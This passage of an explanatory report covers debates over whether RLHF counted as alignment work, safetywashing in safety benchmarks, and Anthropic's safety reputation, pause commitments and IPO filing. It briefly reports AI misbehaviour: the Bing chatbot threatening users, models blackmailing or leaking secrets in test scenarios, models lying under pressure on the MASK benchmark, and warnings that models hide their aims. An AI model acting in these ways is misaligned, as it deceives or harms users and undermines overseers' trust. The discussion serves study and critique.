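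Ngo's other example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which called itself Sydney and sometimes threatened its users. He says it had no RLHF. A single product that differed from ChatGPT in many ways is weak evidence. But Hassabis's remark also supports Ngo's view, and Hassabis had no alignment career to defend, so RLHF probably did matter a good deal to making chatbots that the public wanted to use.

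Someone else might have supplied it. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was already focused on reinforcement learning, had turned to language models because GPT-3 worked so well, and would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good" without any help from alignment researchers. I think this is only partly right, because Schulman was not entirely an outsider to alignment research. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems*.

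 The argument would be stronger with an example from a company that had no safety researchers at all.

### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back could backfire because of what AI researchers call an *overhang*, a stock of unused ingredients for progress, such as computer chips, that someone can suddenly put to use. Without RLHF, he wrote, people would underestimate AI for longer, and change would be faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. To illustrate his reasoning with invented figures, suppose a dangerous model would cost $10 billion to train. If companies have already worked their way up to $1 billion, the next tenfold step needs new data centres and takes years. If caution has kept everyone at $10 million, and a breakthrough then shows investors that they have underestimated AI, companies may multiply their spending a hundredfold before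 anyone has studied the models in between.

Ngo distrusts any argument for doing something dangerous now so that other people will do less of it later. He noticed that people made this argument about whichever ingredient of AI progress they were speeding up themselves, whether algorithms, investment or public awareness, and assumed that some other ingredient would limit the overall pace. If safety researchers find a reason to speed up every ingredient, none will be left to limit it. Chips were the most likely lasting limit. But Ngo cites a figure that AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, so there is now a great deal of money for raising that limit too.

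Many safety researchers also take seriously the possibility of a "software-only" takeoff, in which AI systems improve AI programs so fast that progress no longer depends on new chips. Ngo argues that if they are right, everyone who sped up AI to use up spare chips was bringing that takeoff closer.

Several readers replied that he had misunderstood the argument, which is that AI will improve more slowly once it is close to dangerous, not that powerful AI will arrive later. Progress would be slower because AI would reach that point when fewer chips exist. The last months before AI becomes dangerous matter most, since researchers will have realistic systems to study and governments will have something to react to. A software-only takeoff would also go more slowly with less hardware. One of these readers admitted that impressive demonstrations could also attract more money for chips, which would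 undo the benefit. Another thought that the acceleration had come at almost the worst possible time, because AI systems now look likely to start improving themselves just as the supply of chips is growing fastest.

ChatGPT's history supports the sceptics, because its success drew billions of dollars into the field and so the supply of chips grew instead of running down. The argument that faster progress would reduce the overhang was also convenient for people with other motives. Ngo recalls Altman making it in 2022 or 2023. Ngo took it at face value until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would increase the overhang.

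### What the word "alignment" added

Ngo says he is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he argues that the alignment label made people accept work they should have questioned. In the simplified history he gave one critic, Christiano's early theoretical work was about the alignment problem itself, and his engineering at OpenAI was meant to prepare for more such work. Amodei then scaled up the models, partly so that engineering like Christiano's would succeed. People justified each project by its link to the one before, until building the largest language model in the world could count as a contribution to alignment. Ngo sees very little in the RLHF papers to distinguish them from what "a prescient capabilities-maximizer would have been doing".

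The label removed a reason for researchers to refuse interesting, well-paid work, and it helped OpenAI recruit, as WebGPT shows. Christiano had a reputation for careful thought, and Ngo believes that onlookers treated his presence at OpenAI as evidence that the company's whole strategy was sound, including parts Christiano opposed. Ngo could find no public criticism that Christiano made of OpenAI while he worked there, only an endorsement of its safety team.

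Ngo includes himself in this complaint. When he reread an old post by Adam Shimi about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, he found that he had strongly downvoted it, he thinks because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. In a comment on Ngo's post, a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff recalled that the company advised researchers who were asked about existential risk to say that such alarm came from science fiction and that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design, because expert researchers were building it. Changing this guidance took months of internal lobbying. This is a single recollection, but it describes a clear case of legitimation, in which the company used its experts' presence to close a discussion that some of those experts wanted to have.

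Other recollections count against Ngo. Someone who worked on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team at the time remembers telling everyone involved that the honesty argument for WebGPT was obviously bad, so the label did not persuade everybody. Another commenter noted that Yudkowsky had praised an early paper that used RLHF to train models to summarise text, because the researchers had measured how the method breaks down when they pushed it too far. Ngo was surprised, and said this moved him a little towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. He also withdrew an accusation that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a paper on the gains from scaling, after readers told him OpenAI had delayed it for about six months.

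Ngo's most far-reaching claim is about motives. Some alignment researchers defended language models as a safer path to AGI than reinforcement learning, but then added reinforcement learning to language models at all three companies. Ngo considers this significant evidence of insincerity. But a person could consistently believe that a language model with a little reinforcement learning is safer than a system that learns everything through reinforcement learning. *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* similarly objects to Ngo's word for movements that bring about the opposite of their goals, arguing that ordinary mistakes explain most of the cases.

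It is more plausible that researchers deceive themselves than that they lie. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development*, an earlier post about research that advances both alignment and capabilities, observed that most of the ways such research could help alignment have not happened yet. Researchers can therefore reach any conclusion about whether it does more good than harm, and will naturally prefer the one that lets them do the research.

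Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote the most detailed reply to Ngo. He said that he would have made most of the same choices as Christiano, so he would have to change course if those choices had made things worse, but he doubts that they did. He argues that today's AI systems could be causing much more havoc than they are, that they usually write out their reasoning in words people can monitor, and that they can help with research whose results are hard to check. He credits safety work with some of this, while Ngo attributes most of it to luck. Marks also thinks that progress in alignment will always help to sell AI, because many of the faults that customers notice are alignment faults. If so, RLHF's commercial success is weak evidence about whether it was worth doing. He conceded one point to Ngo, calling the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

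Marks then restated Ngo's case as the argument that even good research improves the reputation of the "AI safety" label, which companies can use to recruit people for work that the researchers themselves think is harmful. Marks said that this argument made a lot of sense. Ngo answered that it was only part of what he meant, because dropping the label would not fix the bad reasoning that had let companies take it over.

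### Technique or label

If OpenAI had developed RLHF in a product team and called it "preference training", the technique would have worked just as well, and Hassabis would still have needed it for a chatbot. Most of Habryka's $10 billion is therefore capability spillover, however much of it is due to RLHF. The alignment label could only change who worked on the technique, how soon they finished and who objected.

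Without the label, WebGPT would probably have lost a few able researchers. OpenAI could have replaced them, since GPT-3 had already made language models attractive to ambitious engineers, and Schulman would have been interested in reinforcement learning without a safety argument. Any delay would more likely have been some months than several years. Irving may have made a larger difference at DeepMind, but he persuaded his colleagues there because he knew what OpenAI was building, which he would have known whatever his job title.

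Without the alignment label, more people might have objected to the work in public. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a reply to an earlier post in Ngo's series, gives reasons to doubt that this would have achieved much. It reviews OpenAI's internal battles, from Musk's departure to the failed attempt to dismiss Altman, and counts only two victories for people concerned with safety. One, over the company's plan to become fully commercial, required pressure from former employees, Nobel laureates and two state attorneys general. *Pragmatisation is the Way Forward* (2026) agrees with Ngo that the field has been politically naive, but expects better norms among researchers to have little effect unless safety advocates also learn to work with regulators, insurers and investors.

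Researchers also got little reward for holding back. Jan Kulveit, whose group in Prague studies the alignment of complex systems, wrote in the discussion of Ngo's post that in early 2023 the group had several ideas for making language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. It published none of them and continued its theoretical work. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has since improved. Kulveit argued that nobody gets credit for work they choose not to do, whereas an alignment team with a successful chatbot can point to it as an achievement.

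The label may have hurt alignment research more than it helped OpenAI's products. Once improving a chatbot counted as alignment, a researcher could spend years on it without reaching the harder problem that had motivated RLHF. Marks defends starting with the simple method, since otherwise nobody could tell whether a more complicated one such as debate was adding anything. But Ngo knows of only two attempts at more principled work on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and says neither got very far. Marks, whose team works on the problem at Anthropic, says he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of the results would also make models more commercially valuable, and he would have to argue with colleagues who want to win the AI race to get those results released.

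## Safety benchmarks that mostly measure general capability

If building a better chatbot can count as alignment research, it is hard to tell progress in safety from progress in AI generally. Researchers usually measure both with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. But a company can raise its score on many safety benchmarks just by training a larger model. When it presents the higher score as progress in safety, critics call this *safetywashing*.

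### A word modelled on "greenwashing"

Adam Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" in a July 2022 LessWrong post of the same name. Scholl modeled it on "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates what it does for the environment. Chevron, for example, spends little on a two-acre butterfly reserve in California and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl's AI example was a new company, known to Scholl only from its website, that planned to train models to operate every kind of software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". A commenter replied that people working on AI ethics were already using the word in 2018. Scholl had searched for earlier uses and found few, perhaps because those conversations took place mostly on Twitter.

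Benchmarks are only one way to safetywash. A company can also pick whichever approach to safety suits it, say "safety" when it means fairness or politeness, or encourage the idea that people who worry about AI are crazy. It can also publicise a safety team while giving it little power.

The comparison with greenwashing is weak because an inspector can measure an oil company's carbon emissions and compare them with its advertisements, but there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI company's work is. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely and tries to stop medical systems from making deadly mistakes may sincerely call that work AI safety. Accusing this person of safetywashing would only express a disagreement about which dangers matter.

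### How to test a safety benchmark

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) offered a partial remedy, a way to check whether a safety benchmark measures anything besides general ability. The method does not measure how safe a model is. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an independent safety group, had the idea for the study. He had earlier written a questionnaire for papers that claim to reduce AI risk.

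They first gathered the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense puzzles. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to have an average of zero and the same spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the twelve scores on which the models differ most. This sum is a model's *capability score*. It accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the scores.

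Next they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, counting a higher safety score as safer. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. (This version of the formula assumes no ties.) Identical rankings give 1, or 100 per cent, and opposite rankings give −1.

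Here is an example with invented scores for five models:

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Misconceptions quiz | Resisting flattery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 40 | −1.9 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 60 | −0.6 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 50 | −0.5 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 0.8 | 60 | 70 |
| E | 90 | 80 | 2.2 | 75 | 40 |

Because there are only two capability tests, the analysis gives them equal weight. The misconceptions quiz ranks the models in the same order as the capability score, except that B and C are swapped. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For the flattery test they add up to 30, so ρ = 1 − 180/120 = −0.5. A company could expect to do better on the quiz by training a more capable model, but probably not on the flattery test.

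A low correlation doesn't mean that a benchmark is good, since random numbers would have one too. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
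| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in scalable oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
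| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" (2024) found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely correlated with general capability. One of these was ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks, a coauthor of the study, had helped create. On some other benchmarks the correlation was negative, meaning that more capable models scored worse on safety. The extreme case was WMDP, which tests for dangerous knowledge, because models that know more in general also know more about weapons.

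Two measures of the same property can differ greatly in how strongly they correlate with general capability. A model is well *calibrated* if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent sure. The RMS calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test was only 20.1 per cent. The correlation was 95.5 per cent for the Brier score, another common measure. The Brier score is the squared calibration error plus the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of being right. Suppose one model is 60 per cent sure of every answer and right 60 per cent of the time, while another is 95 per cent sure and right 95 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the added term is 0.24 for the first model and about 0.05 for the second. Since lower Brier scores are better, the more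 accurate model looks about five times better calibrated.

### Safety by association

Ren and colleagues gave three reasons why capability research passes for safety research. Companies want to look responsible, especially when the public or regulators are watching. Researchers want grants, so they describe their work in terms that appeal to people who fund safety. And people count work as safety research by default if it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher, which the researchers call "safety by association". They wrote that some of this work is "one reframing and a new author list away" from looking like an ordinary capabilities paper.

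Safety by association is a straightforward example of an association effect, but the correlations are not evidence for it, because Ren and colleagues compared benchmarks rather than, for instance, showing reviewers the same paper with and without its authors' names. Their best example of safety by association is scalable oversight. They noted that it was popular with effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but not with other AI researchers, and that much of it amounted to getting better answers to difficult questions.

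A later dispute over Anthropic's fellowship programme for safety researchers shows how hard such cases are to judge. One paper from the programme, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), had Jan Leike and Sam Marks among its authors. In its method, a model labels examples itself, choosing labels that fit together well, and then trains on them. On three tasks, this worked as well as training on correct labels. The method is meant for problems where people can't supply reliable answers, and according to the abstract it can also improve the training of frontier models.

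A critic of a method that rewards coherence objected that few things could do more for capabilities, and that the three benchmarks used to test it showed little about safety. One of them, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model knows that common misconceptions are false. Another, Alpaca, consists almost entirely of innocuous requests, such as one for a sudoku puzzle. Defenders answered that the researchers sincerely cared about safety and that the work was scalable oversight. The critic replied that bad values can be as coherent as good ones, so rewarding coherence would not reliably give a model the right values.

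The researchers relied little on the names of their benchmarks. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues on Anthropic's website, describes TruthfulQA as a test of "common misconceptions" and Alpaca as a test of helpfulness, although the paper lists Alpaca under "helpfulness and harmlessness". In March 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, some of them from the same programme, tested methods of this kind on three realistic difficulties and found that none handled all three reliably. So people in the field treated the method's safety as a question that the original scores had not settled.

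The two sides also disagreed about what "safetywashing" meant. Some took it as an accusation of deliberate deceit. Others meant that money and reputation can bias researchers' judgement without their noticing, which is a more plausible charge but harder to prove or refute.

### What newer benchmarks measure

The 2024 figures are out of date, because correlations change as models improve and today's best systems far surpass the more capable models in the study, such as Llama 3 70B. On TruthfulQA, for example, larger models at first did worse because they repeated more of the misconceptions in their training data, but the trend reversed with still larger models.

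*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure honesty separately from knowledge. It gives a model a reason to say something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement, then asks about the same fact neutrally, several times, to find out what the model believes. It counts a model as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answers, whether or not those are correct. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3 per cent) but less honest (−59.9 per cent), so a company can't do well on this benchmark just by training a model that knows more.

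Other safety benchmarks still have the old problem, but it may be smaller than the 2024 study suggests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other kinds of safety test, but by an average of only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.06 among models released since October 2024. They also found that the scoring method often mattered more than the subject. Benchmarks on which another AI model judges the answers tended to rank models alike. This complicates the 2024 results, because most of that study's twelve capability benchmarks were multiple-choice, as were several of the safety benchmarks that correlated with them.

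Benchmarks for *agents*, AI systems that act through tools such as email, can fail in other ways. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four of them. On one, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. Its official score had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. The official score combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Since 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

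2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69.

Five of the 21 real models scored less than that, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

More capable agents can also be less safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, mentions several with preliminary evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Wang and colleagues at first found that, among 21 models, those with more knowledge were more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, but the correlation shrank from −0.44 to −0.16 when they extended the comparison to 40.

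### Whether companies changed their claims

The best-documented example is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ also includes control questions, in which the passage does supply the answer. Ren and colleagues complained in 2024 that Google DeepMind had reported scores on the control questions as a safety result.

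Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests, and that this was still true of newer models. The warning made little difference to the use of BBQ, which was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic reported one other for Claude Opus 4.6.

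Many companies report results on too few shared safety benchmarks to mislead anyone with them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, nearly all leading developers publish capability results, but reporting on "responsible AI" benchmarks is sparse. AI News noted that Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of these benchmarks tracked by the report. The comparison doesn't include tests that companies design for themselves.

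### Real gains under a misleading name

An improvement that comes with capability can still make people safer. If a hospital replaces a model that often gets drug doses wrong with one that rarely does, fewer patients are harmed, even if the new model differs only in being larger. Ren and colleagues accept that capability can improve properties such as truthfulness, but they argue that if larger models will fix a fault anyway, safety researchers should put their extra effort into faults that will remain or get worse.

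This advice assumes that the improvement would happen without safety researchers, but their work may sometimes be the cause of the correlation. If every leading company adopts a good safety technique, the most capable models will also score as the safest on the benchmark, and Ren and colleagues say that researchers can then move on to other problems. A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful for comparing two training methods on the same model, because the model's general capability is much the same in both cases. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to this use once a benchmark becomes popular.

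A better score also doesn't mean a model is less dangerous overall, since a model that avoids more misconceptions may also know more about making weapons. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81 per cent tested only for risks that researchers had defined in advance. They also point out that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does.

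The label has a narrower effect than the research. If TruthfulQA had been called "Common Misconceptions Quiz", models would give the same answers and sell just as well. But an official would be less likely to take a rising score as a sign that AI companies were learning to prevent deception, and a funder might be more skeptical of a proposal to raise it. The harm from the label is therefore misplaced confidence and misdirected money, and Ren and colleagues don't estimate the size of either. Any single benchmark probably adds little to that confidence, since few officials will look up a BBQ score. They are more likely to rely on a company's general reputation for safety.

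## Anthropic's reputation as the safety company

No AI company has a stronger reputation for safety than Anthropic. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the company of playing down its ties to effective altruism, but grants that many people regard it as the most responsible frontier lab. Anthropic went public in November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). That month Fortune published Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), about an "acrimonious split" between the company and the safety movement that had helped create it. Anthropic's defenders think its reputation pushes the whole industry towards better behaviour, while its critics think the reputation makes one more company in the AI race look responsible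 and helps it compete.

### The case for a careful lab at the frontier

Dario Amodei makes the company's case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how its builders train, test and guard it, so a careful company can make its own models safer. He thinks it can also make other companies' models safer, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they have to compete with it for staff. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

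In this argument, an association effect is one of the main benefits of Anthropic's existence. Rivals copy a safety practice, whether or not they think it makes anyone safer, because it gives Anthropic a good reputation among people they want to hire, and sometimes among customers and journalists.

A lab at the frontier can also study the most capable models. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei compares using 2023 models to study the dangers of advanced AI to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Some researchers outside the labs agree that small models don't show most of the behaviour that worries them. Legislators also listen to leading companies. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger law than the one that passed.

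He acknowledges the main difficulty, that Anthropic has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks the company's record justifies the strategy anyway. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises AI companies, published a list of complaints about Anthropic, and Amodei answered with a list of choices that had cost it money. These included strict filters against help with biological weapons, the delayed release of a model called Mythos, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the dispute with the Pentagon over how it could use Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises Anthropic, reproduced the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He agreed that the costs were substantial, though he thought other considerations had left the company little choice in several cases.

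Anthropic can also point to its research, but other labs publish safety work too. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39 per cent, was about improving human feedback, which also makes products more useful. Another 24 per cent was about mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what the numbers inside a network represent. None was about how to use a model safely if it might be working against its developer. The count leaves out unpublished work and is now more than two years old.

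A newer measure is harder to explain as ordinary product development. In September 2026 Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like that of employees. They can examine Anthropic's training methods as well as its finished models, and can report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Some had started work by late November.

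On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wanted time to improve security and alignment and was not reacting to an incident. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

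The delay is at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it would be giving up half that lead. But six weeks is short compared with the time some people think safety research needs. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants many years of slowdown and an international agreement. If the field needed five more years, six weeks would be about 2 per cent of that time. Lifland still called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction.

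### From staying near the frontier to improving AI with AI

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, researched how to train models to use computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. Zarkesh resigned around the end of August 2026, partly because of doubts about whether the world was better off with Anthropic in it. Three months later, Zarkesh published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026).

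The letter divides the company's strategy into three stages. At first Anthropic was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Finally it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable, not merely acceptable. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors.

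People in the safety community still disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise between the second stage and the third. In an online argument, one critic said that several employees and the early investor Dustin Moskovitz had the impression that the company would not push the frontier forward. Another participant replied that an impression is much weaker than a commitment, and that wishful thinking in the safety community could explain it. If so, Anthropic was known for a promise it may never have made, and people may have accepted jobs there because of it.

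The evidence for where the strategy ended up is better. Calvin's complaints include that Claude now leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI development tasks, and that Anthropic commented "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House published an accord on superintelligence. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three matters on his list better, including this comment.

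Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, closely reads the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October for its share sale. He concludes that the core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A month earlier, Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". A company could hold both positions if it thought recursive self-improvement was unavoidable, but an investor who read the prospectus and a worried citizen who read Amodei would form different ideas of what the company intended to do.

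### The pledge to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was its answer to people who feared that a lab in a race would never stop. The policy listed dangerous abilities that the company would test its models for, and the safeguards it would need if a model had them. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause. It worked out the idea with METR, the testing organisation, and hoped other labs would follow.

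In February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version of the policy. According to Calvin, this version dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals were doing, when it could not give enough assurance that the risk was low. Anthropic had also introduced a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which Calvin says has no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

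Anthropic's promise to pause mattered because it was meant to hold even when keeping it put the company at a disadvantage. A promise to pause only if rivals do is little more than a promise to join an agreement, and no such agreement existed. But if Anthropic had paused alone while less careful companies carried on at full speed, it might have lost its influence without making anyone much safer. The same objection could have been raised when the company first made the promise, so critics can reasonably ask what it expected the promise to achieve.

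The history of these policies also tests Amodei's theory of a Race to the Top. Other labs copied the form, but a safety researcher who had helped propose the original idea wrote in early 2026 that most of their policies were much less strict or less specific than Anthropic's, that many never mentioned withdrawing a model from use, and that even Anthropic had loosened its own. The researcher now thinks voluntary promises by single companies are unlikely to hold. In this case Anthropic moved some way towards its rivals, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

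Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought little had been lost. She argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the policy had always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of present harms, and that Anthropic was now dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. She objects to the company's idea of safety, so keeping the promise to pause would not have resolved her objection.

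The Responsible Scaling Policy still had some value for Anthropic's reputation after the revision. In September 2026, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic accused it of gambling with people's lives. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company defended itself partly by pointing to the policy, which the newspaper said sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. Few readers would have known that the company had withdrawn its promise to pause on its own.

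### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's unusual legal structure on its first page as "consistent with our commitment" to safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of others affected by its conduct and with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. But the founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. Mowshowitz reads the documents as leaving the founders largely in charge, since they and the employees can overrule the trust.

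The section on risks takes up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes the company's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic adds that Claude increasingly does its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to make it safe. It says models have also become better at hiding their aims, and its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". Anthropic also expects that its dispute with the Pentagon could do it "significant reputational harm" even if it wins in court, and Nolan's headline includes Amodei's personal reputation among the company's risk factors.

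Critics have drawn opposite conclusions from warnings of this kind. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that some accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", or describing its products as terrifyingly good in order to sell them. Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus plays down the danger by mentioning extinction only briefly and treating alignment mostly as a routine engineering problem. A list of risk factors can't settle which criticism is right, because companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. Still, it is hard to accuse Anthropic of hiding the danger from investors, who bought a record amount of stock after reading that the company might help to end humanity.

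### How good motives could make a race worse

Zarkesh doesn't accuse Anthropic of insincerity. The letter describes Amodei as driven by care for the world, and gives the company "a great deal of credit" for its outside evaluators, its delayed training run and the researchers it moved to safety. Its argument is about what follows when sincere people believe that their company is better than the others:

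1. Anthropic's employees believe that they understand the dangers of AI, and would give up more than their rivals to avoid them.
2. The world is then safer with Anthropic ahead, so staying ahead becomes a moral duty as well as a commercial aim.
3. A safety measure that might cost the company its lead needs a very strong case, and Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong.
4. This reasoning works only while the rivals look worse. Employees whose self-respect depends on doing good therefore have a motive to go on thinking badly of them.
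5. Slowing the whole industry down requires the labs to trust one another, since outside evaluators can't settle every ambiguity. People who have spent years distrusting OpenAI will find that difficult.

The fourth step is the most original, and some arithmetic makes it clearer. Suppose that by racing, Anthropic raises the chance that it builds the first really dangerous system, instead of a rival, by *q*. The chance of disaster is *a* if Anthropic gets there first and *b* if the rival does. Racing also leaves everyone less time to prepare, which adds *c* to the chance of disaster whoever wins. Racing then reduces the total danger only if

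*q* × (*b* − *a*) > *c*.

If we use invented figures of 20 per cent for *q*, 10 per cent for *a* and 25 per cent for *b*, the left side is 3 percentage points, so racing is worthwhile if the lost time adds less risk than that. If the rival is nearly as careful, and *b* is only 12 per cent, the left side falls to 0.4 points. An employee who comes to think better of OpenAI may therefore have to conclude that years of their work did harm.

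The same sum raises a problem for the Race to the Top. If rivals copy Anthropic's practices, *b* moves towards *a* and it matters less who is ahead, so the strategy's success would remove one of the reasons for continuing it. Amodei has a partial answer, since he sees the lead mainly as a way to influence other companies and denies that the Race to the Top means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. But he uses the simpler argument about China, writing that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

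A belief can be true even if people have a motive to hold it. Anthropic's rivals may be as careless as its employees think, and someone who resigned on principle also has a motive to think the principle was sound. Zarkesh makes two factual claims that can be checked. The first is that Anthropic accelerated the race by pushing the frontier, pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and helping Chinese labs through *distillation*, the training of one model on another's outputs. The letter contains no estimate of how much Anthropic accelerated it. The second is that Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish" attitude to its competitors and to China has held back cooperation.

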